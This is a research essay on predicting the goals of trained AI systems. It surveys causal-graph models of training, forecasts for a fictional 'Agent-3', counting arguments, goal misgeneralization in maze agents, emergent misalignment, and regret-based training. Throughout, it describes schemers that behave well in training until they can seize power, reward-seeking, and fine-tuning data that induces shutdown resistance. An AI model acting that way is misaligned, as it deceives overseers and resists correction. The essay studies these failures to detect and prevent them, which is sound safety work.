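A list made this way should include goals with less than the maximum fitness. Training doesn't push systems to the best possible score, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying some tricks that would have earned more. The agent with the intended goal, which scored 11 points, could therefore survive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which fitness updates a prior. We should expect the result to resemble a draw from the updated distribution, so the system may not end up with the goal that earns the most reward.

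Several considerations feed into the prior:

- A language model's initial training on human text still shapes much of its behaviour after reinforcement learning. This influence will probably shrink as reinforcement learning grows.
- Networks may favour simple goals. A single goal that works in every context may need fewer parameters than a kludge.
- Networks may also favour quick computations. A reward-seeker can skip the reasoning by which a schemer works out that reward serves its long-term goal, and a habit can be quicker still.
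- A schemer that never does anything in training except pursue reward may lose its other tendencies and become a reward-seeker.
- Developers may make the intended goal very salient to the system by describing it in writing.
- There are many possible long-term goals, and all of them lead to scheming, which may make schemers more likely.

These considerations favor different candidates, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign weights to them. One commenter doubted that speed belongs on the list, since slowness should matter only if it reduces reward. The reply was that a penalty for long answers works through reward, but a network's fixed depth limits how many steps it can compute in sequence regardless of reward.

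Another commenter thought the prior deserved more attention than fitness, because the first dangerous systems will probably be far from optimal. They also noted that companies now shape motivations largely through text, for example by training a model on documents about itself, and that each of the three families could turn out well or badly in deployment. The reply partly agreed, but maintained that schemers are far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, and that the graph can include text-based training because it covers any process that selects behaviour, though the selection may be complicated.

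Some researchers believe that training builds motivations in small steps, each depending heavily on the ones before. An agent caught cheating early in training might never try it again, even when a subtler version would have been rewarded. Researchers have measured effects of training order on what agents learn to prefer. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be much help if such effects are strong, because its graph of a single typical episode leaves out the order of training events.

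### Six hypotheses about a future agent

Kokotajlo wrote his forecast to decide what goals to give "Agent-3", a fictional AI system in a scenario set in 2027. Agent-3 is a language agent that can do the work of a research engineer. Its developers train it on games, coding problems, computer tasks and records of AI research, and other programs do most of the scoring. A written specification tells it how to behave. The forecast has six hypotheses about the goals that would result:

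1. Agent-3 follows the written specification, even where the developers meant something else. The obvious objection is that training would wear away any rule that costs reward.
2. It follows the developers' intentions, even against the specification. But the specification has a more direct part in the scoring, and hundreds of employees may intend different things.
3. It follows an unintended version of either. It might keep "always be honest" but come to interpret it loosely enough to allow misleading statements, because a strict reading gets in the way of finishing tasks.
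4. It seeks reward, or does whatever training would have rewarded. Kokotajlo notes that few people are obsessed with their own reward circuitry, and that developers could expose such a system by rewarding it for something the specification clearly forbids.
5. It pursues proxies that went along with reward in training, or "instrumentally convergent" goals such as knowledge and resources, which are useful for almost any purpose.
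6. It has some other goal. It might act out science-fiction stories about AI, reach its own conclusions through moral philosophy, or adopt whichever simple goal gives it a reason to do well in training.

The forecast also considers two kinds of compromise between goals. In a weighted compromise, the agent balances several goals in every situation, as a person might give a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues one goal when some condition holds and another goal otherwise. Kokotajlo imagines a firm that maximises profit until a disaster strikes right outside its offices, when its staff drop everything to help. Under a weighted compromise, the firm would already have been donating to disaster relief elsewhere.

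In the forecast, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | Daniel (Kokotajlo) | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
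| Proxies or convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The categories can overlap, so the columns don't have to sum to 100%. The first six rows add up to 260%, 250% and 250%, which means each forecaster expected about two and a half of the six kinds to matter. All three thought an if-else compromise was likely.

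The forecasters gave "other" goals 50%, 90% and 50%, and proxies or convergent goals 50%, 80% and 50%. So the people who drew up the list thought its catch-all category was at least as likely as not to matter. Kokotajlo uses "other" for a few specific suggestions and for anything the rest of the list leaves out. Thomas gave this category his highest figure of the six, and gave reward-seeking only a 5% chance of featuring prominently, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. With disagreements this large, the percentages are a poor reason to drop any category from a list. Kokotajlo calls the forecasters extremely uncertain and presents the numbers as guesses.

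### From a family to a testable goal

The main weakness of both approaches is that most of their entries are families of goals, which researchers can't test directly. "Agent-3 pursues a proxy" and "the agent is a kludge" are both compatible with almost any behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that their definition of a motivation can describe any system, because we can say that it wants to take exactly the action it takes in each context. They consider this an advantage, since the same framework covers both habits and long-term plans. But a description that fits every possible action can't predict which one the system will take. A commenter who found the post hard to follow asked for more precise definitions of its basic terms, including "motivation" and "context".

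A family of candidate goals becomes useful once someone specifies an outcome, a situation and a prediction that could turn out to be false. Kokotajlo does this with an agent that played thousands of computer games early in its training. Such an agent might have learned to make any visible score go up. He imagines testing this by adding a shiny score counter to its office chat program and seeing whether the counter distracts it from its work. The agent should know that the counter no longer affects its training, so that reward-seeking can be ruled out as an explanation.

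The schemer in the worked example also needed a more specific goal. The company can't predict from "a long-term goal" whether the agent will agree to retire in return for free disk space, but it can from "empty disks for ten years". However, the graph didn't suggest disk space, and any other long-term goal would also have earned 13 points. If gaining power is the only harm that concerns the company, it might list all such goals as a single entry, "seeks power once it can do so safely". This would meet the standard for an adequate list where the different schemers make the same harmful choice, but the company couldn't use it to predict which of them would accept a particular deal.

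There are many more candidates if motivations can operate only in narrow contexts. If an agent does ten kinds of task and could have any of four motivations in each, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A researcher who knows the ten kinds can examine them one at a time, which leaves only 40 pairs of a task and a motivation. But the agent's motivation may depend on something other than the kind of task, such as whether a human is likely to read the result. The researcher would then have to discover what it depends on before running the right tests.

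If a motivation is confined to one context, it needs to correlate with reward only in that context during training. More motivations can therefore have high fitness than if each had to do so in every context.

### Causes missing from the graph

The graph contains only the causes its author thought of. In the original file example, every temporary file was also old. If that is still true here, an agent that wants to delete old files other than spreadsheets, and to impress the reader, would earn 13 points. This combination of goals isn't in the table because the reward formula doesn't mention age. Someone would first have to add age to the graph as a correlate of correct deletion, and nothing in the graph suggests adding age before any other feature. This method is therefore better at finding goals about the training process than goals about confounded features of the task.

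The reward model contains many more possible causes. It is a single point on the graph, but it is itself a network with preferences learned from data. A commenter on *From personas to intentions*, a post about studying the motivations of AI models, suggests interpreting such preference models directly to predict the goals of the systems trained on them. In the worked example, this might reveal that the reward model also scores short reports or formal language highly, and each such discovery would add a candidate. Another commenter on the post warns that diagrams of a model's motivations easily become very messy.

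Mallen and Shlegeris list several omissions from their basic graph. It has no place for memory that copies of a system share and rewrite, although ideas could spread through that memory without further training. It also omits reflection, in which a system thinks about its own goals and revises them. The comment announcing the post's promotion on its host site called reflection likely to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that long reasoning could produce preferences quite separate from anything training selected, but they regard current discussion of such processes as speculative.

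A commenter also asked what happens when a system keeps learning after deployment. The answer was to choose a time and replace "influence in deployment" on the graph with "influence at that time". This works in principle, but the developer then has to predict what the system will experience in use. Mallen has since argued that a system with largely benign motivations can develop dangerous ones during deployment, and he considers this the most plausible route to consistently adversarial AI in the near future. A list of candidate goals that was complete at release could then become incomplete even if the developers change nothing.

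### The dispute over counting arguments

One argument that schemers are more likely than reward-seekers is that there are many more possible schemers, because almost any long-term goal can lead an AI to scheme. Mallen and Shlegeris include this argument among their priors, but a commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

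In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) make the objection by comparing goals with overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data. Far more settings of a network's parameters overfit than generalise, so a similar counting argument would predict that trained networks usually fail on new data. They present a classifier with many nearby settings that fit the training data almost perfectly but score below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training avoided all of these settings and reached 98.5%. The CoinRun agents improved after training in which the coin was moved in 2% of levels. This also supports the objection, since countless strange goals would still have fitted that training.

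*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to raise a more basic problem, which is that "random" has no definite meaning until we say how we are choosing. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

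Goals behave in the same way. In the original file example, training confounded three features, and we might ask what share of the goals that fit would delete some file without the temporary label:

- If we count every possible table of choices, 56 of 64 goals would do so, or 88%.
- If we count only goals that depend on a single feature, two of three would, or 67%.
- If we count rules of the form "delete a file that has all of these features", three of seven would, or 43%.

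Nothing in the training data tells us which way to count.

A defender of counting replied in the comments that the choice matters less than it seems, because under almost any reasonable way of describing the possible minds, friendly ones make up a tiny fraction unless we deliberately build very specific information into the description. The post's author answered that what matters is the selection process, and gave an analogy from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still allowed that counting provides some evidence, which gets weaker the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

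The philosopher Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that they should argue directly that training disfavours schemers, if there is positive evidence for it. Such evidence would matter even to people who worry about schemers because of counting arguments.

The dispute matters more for removing candidates from the list than for adding them. A large count is a reason to investigate a family of goals, and adding an entry takes little work. But the weakness of counting arguments is not a safe reason to remove schemers, nor is it safe to remove the intended goal just because it is one of many.

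### World-model agents trained on video

The same exercise only partly works for an agent such as Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recordings and practised in rollouts generated by its world model. Its graph runs from the policy's actions to the situations the world model predicts, then to the reward model's score, and finally to the policy's influence in the real game.

Suppose the task is to obtain a diamond. The graph gives at least three candidates. The agent may want the diamond, or it may want whatever the reward model responds to, such as the picture of a diamond in the inventory. It may also have learned to exploit mistakes in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of moves produces a diamond, the agent gets full reward for those moves in imagination, even though they would get none in the game. A researcher could look for this candidate by comparing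 the imagined results of the agent's actions with the real ones.

Other entries can be removed for now. The agent can scheme to reach deployment only if it has some idea that deployment exists, and it is unlikely to get that idea from recordings of Minecraft. It also has no written specification to follow or reinterpret, and no stories about AI to act out. If its training includes imitating human players, it might act out their habits instead, building shelters or collecting flowers because players often do. A developer who added a language model to the agent would have to restore these entries.

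Some world models learn only to predict the next moments of a video. Their training selects for accurate predictions, so the graph has no path from the choice of an action to selection, and no candidate goals can be derived from it. If developers then add a planner, the candidates have to be derived from how the developers made the component that scores the futures the planner evaluates.

Even where the graph applies, it does not rank confounded features of the scene. Kokotajlo discusses a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. In new mazes, it headed for the top-right corner and went past cheese that was elsewhere. "Get the cheese", "go to the top-right corner, then get the cheese", and "get cheese in the top right and avoid it elsewhere" all earned the same reward in training. Kokotajlo attributes the result to which concepts were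 easiest for the network to learn as goals, and he calls predicting this more an art than a science.

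## Predicting candidates from agents with known training histories

Researchers can also find out by experiment which confounded features tend to become goals. They train many agents in different ways, record the goal each one pursues, and look for a pattern that predicts which goal a new agent will pursue. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small maze-running agents. Researchers working on language models similarly try to predict the side effects of training data before using it.

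### Training agents on coloured shapes

The mazes are 8-by-8 grids with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees each maze as an image. Each maze contains a goal object, which is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The object looks the same throughout a stage of training, so an agent trained on red crosses could learn to pursue red things, crosses, or both.

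Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 96 agents with a two-stage history, and 108 in all.

To find out what goals the agents had, the researchers put each one in mazes with two objects. These tests added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

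These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave every object a single score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs, averaged over 298 agents, including additional ones trained with a "distractor", a second object that didn't affect the reward. The average excludes pairs where the agent's preference was smaller than 10 percentage points. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though nothing in training had required them.

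Some features became goals more easily than others. Among the 12 agents with one stage of training, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

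Agents often kept goals from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward for 3 million steps.

Old goals could also block new ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, it came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably. In some two-stage runs, the average reward didn't dip when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. A developer watching the reward could not have told that the agent was still following an old goal.

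### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

1. The ten numbers, w, are the latent variables. A table of numbers called the saliency matrix, S, converts them into a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
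2. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
3. Simulated training adjusts w in small steps to increase J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The first term rewards success. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when p is 1/2 and so keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The number τ controls its strength.
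4. A second stage of training starts with the values of w that the first stage produced.
5. The researchers compare the predicted choices with the real ones and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference. One set of 57 such numbers serves all 298 agents.

Without a distractor, J stops increasing once v reaches 1/τ. Training therefore raises the goal object's value to a fixed level and then has no further effect, which is enough to explain both persistence and blocking. Suppose τ is 0.5 (so the level is 2), all features are equally salient, and every value starts at zero.

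| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage in the last row, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 1 more, which it divides between red and cross. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds, so this agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross even though its latest training was on crosses.

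The fitted learning rates, which set how quickly each feature gains value, are 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamonds and 1.59 for black. The order of the first three fits the two agents described earlier. S also lets training on one feature change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive.

The researchers measured the error as the KL divergence between the real and predicted choices, and compared the method with simpler ones:

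| Method | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Giving every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The lowest error that any such scores could achieve is 0.092, reached by fitting separate scores for every object and every agent directly to the agent's choices. The method gets almost 80% of the way from uninformed guessing to that limit. When fitted to all the agents, the method picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object.

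Mallen and Shlegeris worried that their causal graph would be less useful if training order had strong effects. Order did affect these agents, but ignoring it made the predictions only slightly worse. Ignoring the first stage worsened them much more. A list of candidate goals should therefore include what each earlier stage of training rewarded, even if the last stage rewarded something else.

### Features nobody measured

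Brown and Young chose colour and shape before they trained any agents, and their method needs a complete description of each object in those terms. It can rank these features but can't discover others. For example, if an agent preferred whichever object was closer, this preference would mostly average out and look like indifference between the two objects, because each pair appears in 100 mazes with random positions.

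A poor fit can at least suggest that a description of the agents' values is missing something. If each object's value has to be the sum of a colour value and a shape value, the lowest possible error is 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object has its own score. Some objects must therefore have been worth more or less to the agents than the sum of their colour and shape values. A researcher can infer from this that the description needs improving, but not what to add to it.

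The ranking may also differ for other systems. All the agents used convolutional networks, which earlier research had found tend to classify images by shape rather than colour. A world-model agent learns some of its features by predicting what it will see, so other features may be salient to it. The researchers also trained only one agent for each history, although the many similar histories partly make up for this.

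In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It was trained on 25-step episodes, with monsters present for almost all of that time. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

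Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such failures are. In 2022 they called for researchers to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied. Brown and Young's experiment doesn't provide this fraction, because it covers only a few features they picked in advance. To estimate it, researchers would need a fair sample of all the fixed features, which is hard to draw without first listing them.

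### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow set of data can affect its behaviour in unexpected areas. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

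The candidate goal "write insecure code", probably the first that someone would have listed from this training data, doesn't predict toxic answers to ordinary questions. The educational version suggests that the code's apparent purpose matters as much as the code itself. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in attributing the effect to a broad misaligned persona that the model adopts. A candidate such as "behave as a malicious assistant would" fits both the insecure code and the toxic answers.

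Some people said afterwards that the result was obvious because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a reply from Owain Evans, one of the researchers, who wrote that the team had surveyed other researchers before publishing and that those who didn't know the results did not expect them. This is the team's own account, but a survey taken before publication is better evidence than people's later memories of what they expected.

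Other narrow datasets also cause emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London had produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, and also found that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance.

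The measurements are also fragile. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies still use the original evaluation method, whose results depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A researcher building a candidate list therefore needs to know which behaviours changed, not just the overall rate.

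### Predicting side effects before training

If developers could predict such effects from the data, they could add the right candidates before training a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do this by imitating the effect of training inside a model that they hadn't yet fine-tuned:

1. They ran each training example through the model and recorded its internal activations at the end of the example.
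2. They averaged these activations over the dataset to get one vector, h, for each layer of the network.
3. They asked the model test questions and added α·h to its activations while it answered, where α is a number that sets the strength.

They used data that seemed to have nothing to do with pandas, for example, but that made models trained on it more likely to name the panda as their favourite animal. Keyword searches and GPT-4o both failed to find anything suspicious in the data. The results for the model Qwen3-14B were:

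| Favourite named by the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases, although it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York City it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer forecasting a model's behavior wouldn't know in advance which value would work best. The method needs only about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but someone must already suspect a preference for pandas to test for it.

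Chen and colleagues built a larger test, with over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each question, forecasters predicted whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure, by more than harmless training would. Forecasters were scored by AUROC, the probability that a case in which the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than a case in which it didn't. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, where guessing would score 0.5.

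Their own forecaster reached 0.801 on models and datasets that it hadn't seen before. A language model rates how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of failure. A simple statistical model then combines four numbers: the failure's rating, the highest rating across all 16 failures, how often the failure appeared in other training runs, and how often the target model already showed it. The forecaster relies almost entirely on the highest rating, which indicates how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general.

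That number might help with failures nobody has named. It correlated at 0.79 with how many kinds of failure appeared after training, so a high value could be a sign that the developers' list is too short. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this in future work by hiding some kinds of failure from the forecaster. But the number is the highest of 16 ratings for named failures, so it could miss a problem unlike any of them. They also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

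Predicting how one trait affects another is also difficult. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 64% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so 60% of the time.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and acting distressed, and used automated searches to find ordinary-looking training data that would produce each one. The searches produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The searches used a small model, but 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models the researchers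 tried.

Twenty-one machine learning researchers each read eight datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Any behaviour that the dataset did produce counted as correct. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, but random guessing would have been right half the time because many datasets produced several behaviours. Many of the model's correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets caused. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

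In another test, closer to drawing up a candidate list, Ye and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 examples from a dataset, without the list of behaviours, and asked for four possible side effects. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. Such guesses take little effort to collect, and a researcher could turn each one into a candidate goal.

The 19% isn't an estimate of what this approach would miss in ordinary training, because Ye and colleagues searched for data that would fool language models, and their datasets are tiny compared with those that companies use. The score also covers only the eight behaviours they set out to produce. They had no test for side effects outside those eight, so a correct guess about one would have counted as a mistake.

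## Searching for situations that separate unnamed goals

Developers can also look for situations in which a system does badly at the intended goal, without first guessing what else it might be pursuing. If a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it has failed, even if no one has considered that its goal might be to reach the right-hand end of the level. Developers can then study that level to work out a candidate goal. They can also add many similar levels to training, which may remove the proxy goal before anyone has named it.

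In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train agents on the situations where the agents' regret is currently highest.

### Average regret and maximum regret

A level is one complete situation, such as a maze with its walls and objects in particular places. If V(π; θ) is the score that a policy π can expect in a level θ, then

regret(π; θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

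A policy's regret is zero when no other policy could do better. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy scores zero, so every policy has zero regret.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score over the training levels, which amounts to minimising average regret. Minimax regret training tries to make the highest regret in any level as low as possible. Suppose that one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and that a policy pursuing the proxy goal loses 1 point there and nothing elsewhere:

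- Its average regret is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.
- Its maximum regret is 1.

Correcting this policy would raise the average score only slightly, so training on that average does little to correct it, and a developer who watches the average would hardly notice the problem.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find a rare distinguishing level. The chance that n random levels include no distinguishing one is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If only one level in a million were distinguishing, the developer would need about three million levels for the same chance of finding one. They would also have to check each level individually, because the policy loses only about 3 points in total over 2,995 levels.

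Minimax regret training therefore uses an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the current policy has high regret:

1. The adversary draws new levels from a generator. The policy plays them, and the adversary estimates its regret in each.
2. The adversary keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
3. The policy trains on levels from the store. As it improves, its regret in them falls and other levels take their place.
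4. Some adversaries also make small random changes to stored levels and keep the new versions that have high regret.

A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in many levels where the cheese is away from its usual place, so these levels tend to fill the store even if nobody specifies for the adversary what they have in common.

To list candidate goals, a developer could run the same search on a finished agent without training it further, and examine the stored levels. This would suit the standard proposed earlier for an adequate list, because the search looks for choices that are harmful by the intended goal and ignores harmless differences between goals.

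### Why rare levels matter in theory

Training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if no training situation separates that goal from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this to training in which such situations occur, but only rarely.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than C, where scores run from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. Because real training is imprecise, the analysis assumes that it may output any policy whose average score is within ε of the best.

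Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, training may output a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC on average. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, that loss is well within the allowed limit. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 points in each, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

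The second theorem concerns a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Such a policy scores within ε of the best on any mixture of the levels:

1. If a policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle do the best thing in every level. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret in any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

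This argument doesn't depend on what the proxy goal is, so developers don't need to name it. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose that in some levels a reward worth 1 point is behind one of two doors, and the agent can't tell which. The best a policy can do is choose at random, which gives an expected regret of 0.5. A policy could then lose up to 0.5 points in each of the other levels without raising its maximum regret, so training could leave in place a proxy goal that loses 0.4 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the other levels.

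The theorem covers only the levels that the adversary can propose. The schemers described earlier behave well until they have a real opportunity to gain power, so regret would expose them only if the generator could convincingly imitate that opportunity.

### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes. For each environment they wrote one generator that made mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that made mostly distinguishing ones. They trained agents with 0.001% to 10% of the levels coming from the second generator, and also with 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on levels from that generator.

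The baseline was domain randomization, which trains on fresh random levels from a fixed mixture. The last column of the table shows approximately what share of those levels had to be distinguishing levels for the baseline to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
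| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Langosco and colleagues had found that a 2% share of distinguishing levels was enough in CoinRun, so the share needed varies considerably between environments. Including some distinguishing levels isn't always enough. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained for 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels if each gets one run of 128 steps. With a 1% share, they would have seen roughly 16,000 distinguishing levels and still misgeneralized.

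The researchers compared this baseline with two adversaries. Prioritized level replay (PLR) can only store and reuse levels from the generator, while ACCEL can also edit them. In Cheese in the Corner, both prevented goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels had a 1% share. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it did well in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested. Training with an adversary took about twice as long, at 80 minutes rather than 40 for each of the two cheese environments.

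Longer training was a poor substitute for an adversary. In Cheese on a Dish, training with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps helped when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, it still did worse than most of the adversarial methods after 200 million steps.

Exact regret is hard to calculate because it requires knowing the best possible score in each level. In Keys and Chests, the researchers' program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every maze. It could do this only because the researchers had written out the rules and the intended goal.

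Another estimate needs no such knowledge. It is the highest score the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average score. This estimate can miss the failures that matter. Suppose an agent could earn 3 points in a level but always wastes time on keys and has never earned more than 1. If its current average is also 1, its estimated regret is 0, although its real regret is 2. In Keys and Chests, where agents rarely get high scores in distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

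Searching for low scores avoids the need to estimate regret, but it favors unsolvable levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels stored by adversaries with this objective were mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents performed badly even in non-distinguishing levels.

Some agents trained with an adversary also had blind spots. The researchers placed the cheese on each of 122 squares in one maze and found positions where these agents still failed. A developer who tested only a few positions could easily miss these failures.

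The experiments don't show how often such failures would arise if the setup didn't encourage them. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish six times and the cheese once, to make the dish more prominent. When the input marked the dish only once, even domain randomization was fairly robust. This fits the earlier finding that some features become goals more easily than others.

### What the generator and the reward must provide

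Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in distinguishing levels once the search identifies them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. Developers don't have to know the proxy goal or identify the distinguishing levels themselves.

These assumptions can require less foresight than listing confounded features. In the file example, the researcher never thought of backups, but a generator that produced random files, some with backups and some without, would still expose an agent that deletes old files when they have no backup. The reward would be correct if it depended only on the "temporary" label. But if the generator copied every test file from the scratch folder, all would have backups and the search would find nothing.

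The edits in the maze experiments show the same dependence. In the main experiments, ACCEL could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but it couldn't move the cheese, so it couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers added an edit that moved the cheese to a random square, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training levels were all non-distinguishing. The researchers hadn't told ACCEL that the corner was a proxy goal, but they had chosen to let it change the cheese's position.

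### When the generator is a learned world model

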